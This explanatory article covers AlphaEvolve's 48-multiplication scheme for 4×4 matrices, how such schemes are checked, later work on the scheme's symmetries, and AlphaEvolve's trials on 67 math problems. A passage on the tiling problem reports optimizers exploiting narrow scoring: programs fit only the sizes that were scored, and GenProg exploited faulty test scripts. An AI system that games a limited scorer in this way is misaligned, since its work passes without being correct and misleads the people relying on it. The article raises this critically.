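AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each of the 16 entries in the product is a sum of four products, so the ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks, and again each time two blocks are multiplied, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

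AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying two 4×4 matrices uses 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls it the first such scheme, although others had already announced a similar result. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had reached 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

The saving grows when the entries are themselves large matrices. Multiplying two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns means applying the scheme at five nested levels. This takes about 10 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method but many more additions.

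### Checking every pair of matrices

Part of Strassen's method shows how the check works. Call the entries of the first matrix a11, a12 and so on, and those of the second b11, b12 and so on. Two of his seven products are

```
p1 = a11 × (b12 − b22)
p2 = (a11 + a12) × b22
```

and their sum is

```
p1 + p2 = a11 b12 − a11 b22 + a11 b22 + a12 b22
        = a11 b12 + a12 b22
```

This is what the top right entry of the answer should be. The unwanted a11 b22 cancels whatever the numbers are, so nobody has to check the result with particular matrices.

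The 48-step scheme has the same form. Each step multiplies a weighted sum of entries of the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries of the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the 48 products. Multiplying out the products gives each of the answer's 16 entries 256 coefficients, one for each pairing of an entry from the first matrix with an entry from the second, or 4,096 in all. In a correct scheme, 64 particular coefficients are 1 and the rest are 0. Checking them is enough to prove that the scheme works for every pair of matrices, just as the zero-one principle lets a finite test cover every input to a sorting network.

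The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the scheme. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, AlphaEvolve improved the procedure that searches for schemes instead of searching for them directly. So even someone who fully understood the evolved program would know how the search found the 48 products, but not why those products are enough.

### What mathematicians made of the scheme

The number 49 came from applying Strassen's method twice, which gives 7 × 7, but 48 had no such obvious explanation. It was also odd that multiplying real numbers should require using complex ones.

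The detour turned out to be unnecessary. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) used the fact that one scheme can be turned into many others. For matrices A and B and any invertible matrices U, V and W,

```
(U⁻¹ A V) (V⁻¹ B W) = U⁻¹ (A B) W
```

So one can transform A and B, run the scheme on the results, and undo the transformation at the end. If these extra steps go into the weights, the result is a new scheme that still has 48 multiplications. Dumas and colleagues found a transformation that makes all the weights ordinary fractions. One of the simpler products is now

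```
(a12 + a22 + a32 + a42) × (b12 + b22 + b13 + b23)
```

The new scheme works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2, so the complex numbers in the version AlphaEvolve found were not necessary.

To find the transformation, Dumas and colleagues first looked for symmetries. They used a set of 32 transformations that only shuffle the 48 steps. These transformations divide the steps into a family of 16 and a family of 32, and applying them to any one member produces the rest of its family. So the whole scheme follows from two steps, which they call seeds, and the rules for four of the transformations.

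That is much shorter than a list of 48 steps, but it shows only how the steps are related. It doesn't explain why families grown from these two seeds add up to matrix multiplication. Dumas and colleagues say that the origins of such symmetries are unclear, even in schemes that people found decades ago. By comparison, Sergeev could say what each stage of Green's sorting network achieves.

*Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) credits Li, Wang and Hu with a version of the scheme that contains an adjustable number t, which can have any value except 0. It proves that any genuinely different 48-step scheme differs from each of these in at least four steps, so replacing three or fewer products can't turn one into another. This helps explain why a search that makes only small changes would have trouble here, but it doesn't rule out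 a 47-step scheme elsewhere.

### Sixty-seven problems

In a broader study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. In some cases, the results for particular inputs led to a formula for all inputs.

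One of the problems, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 by 2,025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112. This fits the formula k² + 2k − 3 for grids whose side length is a square number, k², since 2,025 is 45².

Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for grids of every size, but they scored it only on grids whose side is a square number. It found the best tiling for all of those. Some of its programs generated the correct solution directly, while others found a working solution without identifying the mathematical principle behind it. The researchers plotted one program's results on all sizes and found that it gave the best tiling for only some of the other sizes.

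This is like Koza's spirals, where the score covered 194 dots but not the space between them. The prompt included a request for a general construction, but the score didn't reward one. Georgiev and colleagues point this out and suggest scoring all sizes as a natural next experiment.

A limited score can also reward a false answer. Suppose a problem asks for a function that stays positive for every x between 0 and 1, but the scorer tests only 1,000 values of x. A program may then score higher by producing a function that dips below zero between those values. A search that tries many thousands of programs is likely to find such a gap if it improves the score, as GenProg did with its faulty test scripts. The scorer for the 48-step scheme has no such gap if it checks all 4,096 coefficients exactly.

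### Proofs that a machine can check

Few mathematical claims can be verified by checking a list of coefficients. For the rest, a proof assistant such as Lean can provide a complete check. Someone writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The check works even if the proof is long and ugly, and regardless of whether a person, an evolutionary search or a language model wrote it.

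A reader still has to trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement means what it should. For example, a theorem about tilings of grids whose size is a square number would not cover other sizes, even if a computer had checked the proof. The reader may also still not know why the theorem is true.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They did not come from genetic programming. Many have proofs in Lean, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that these cover about 42 percent of the main results. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in a proof.
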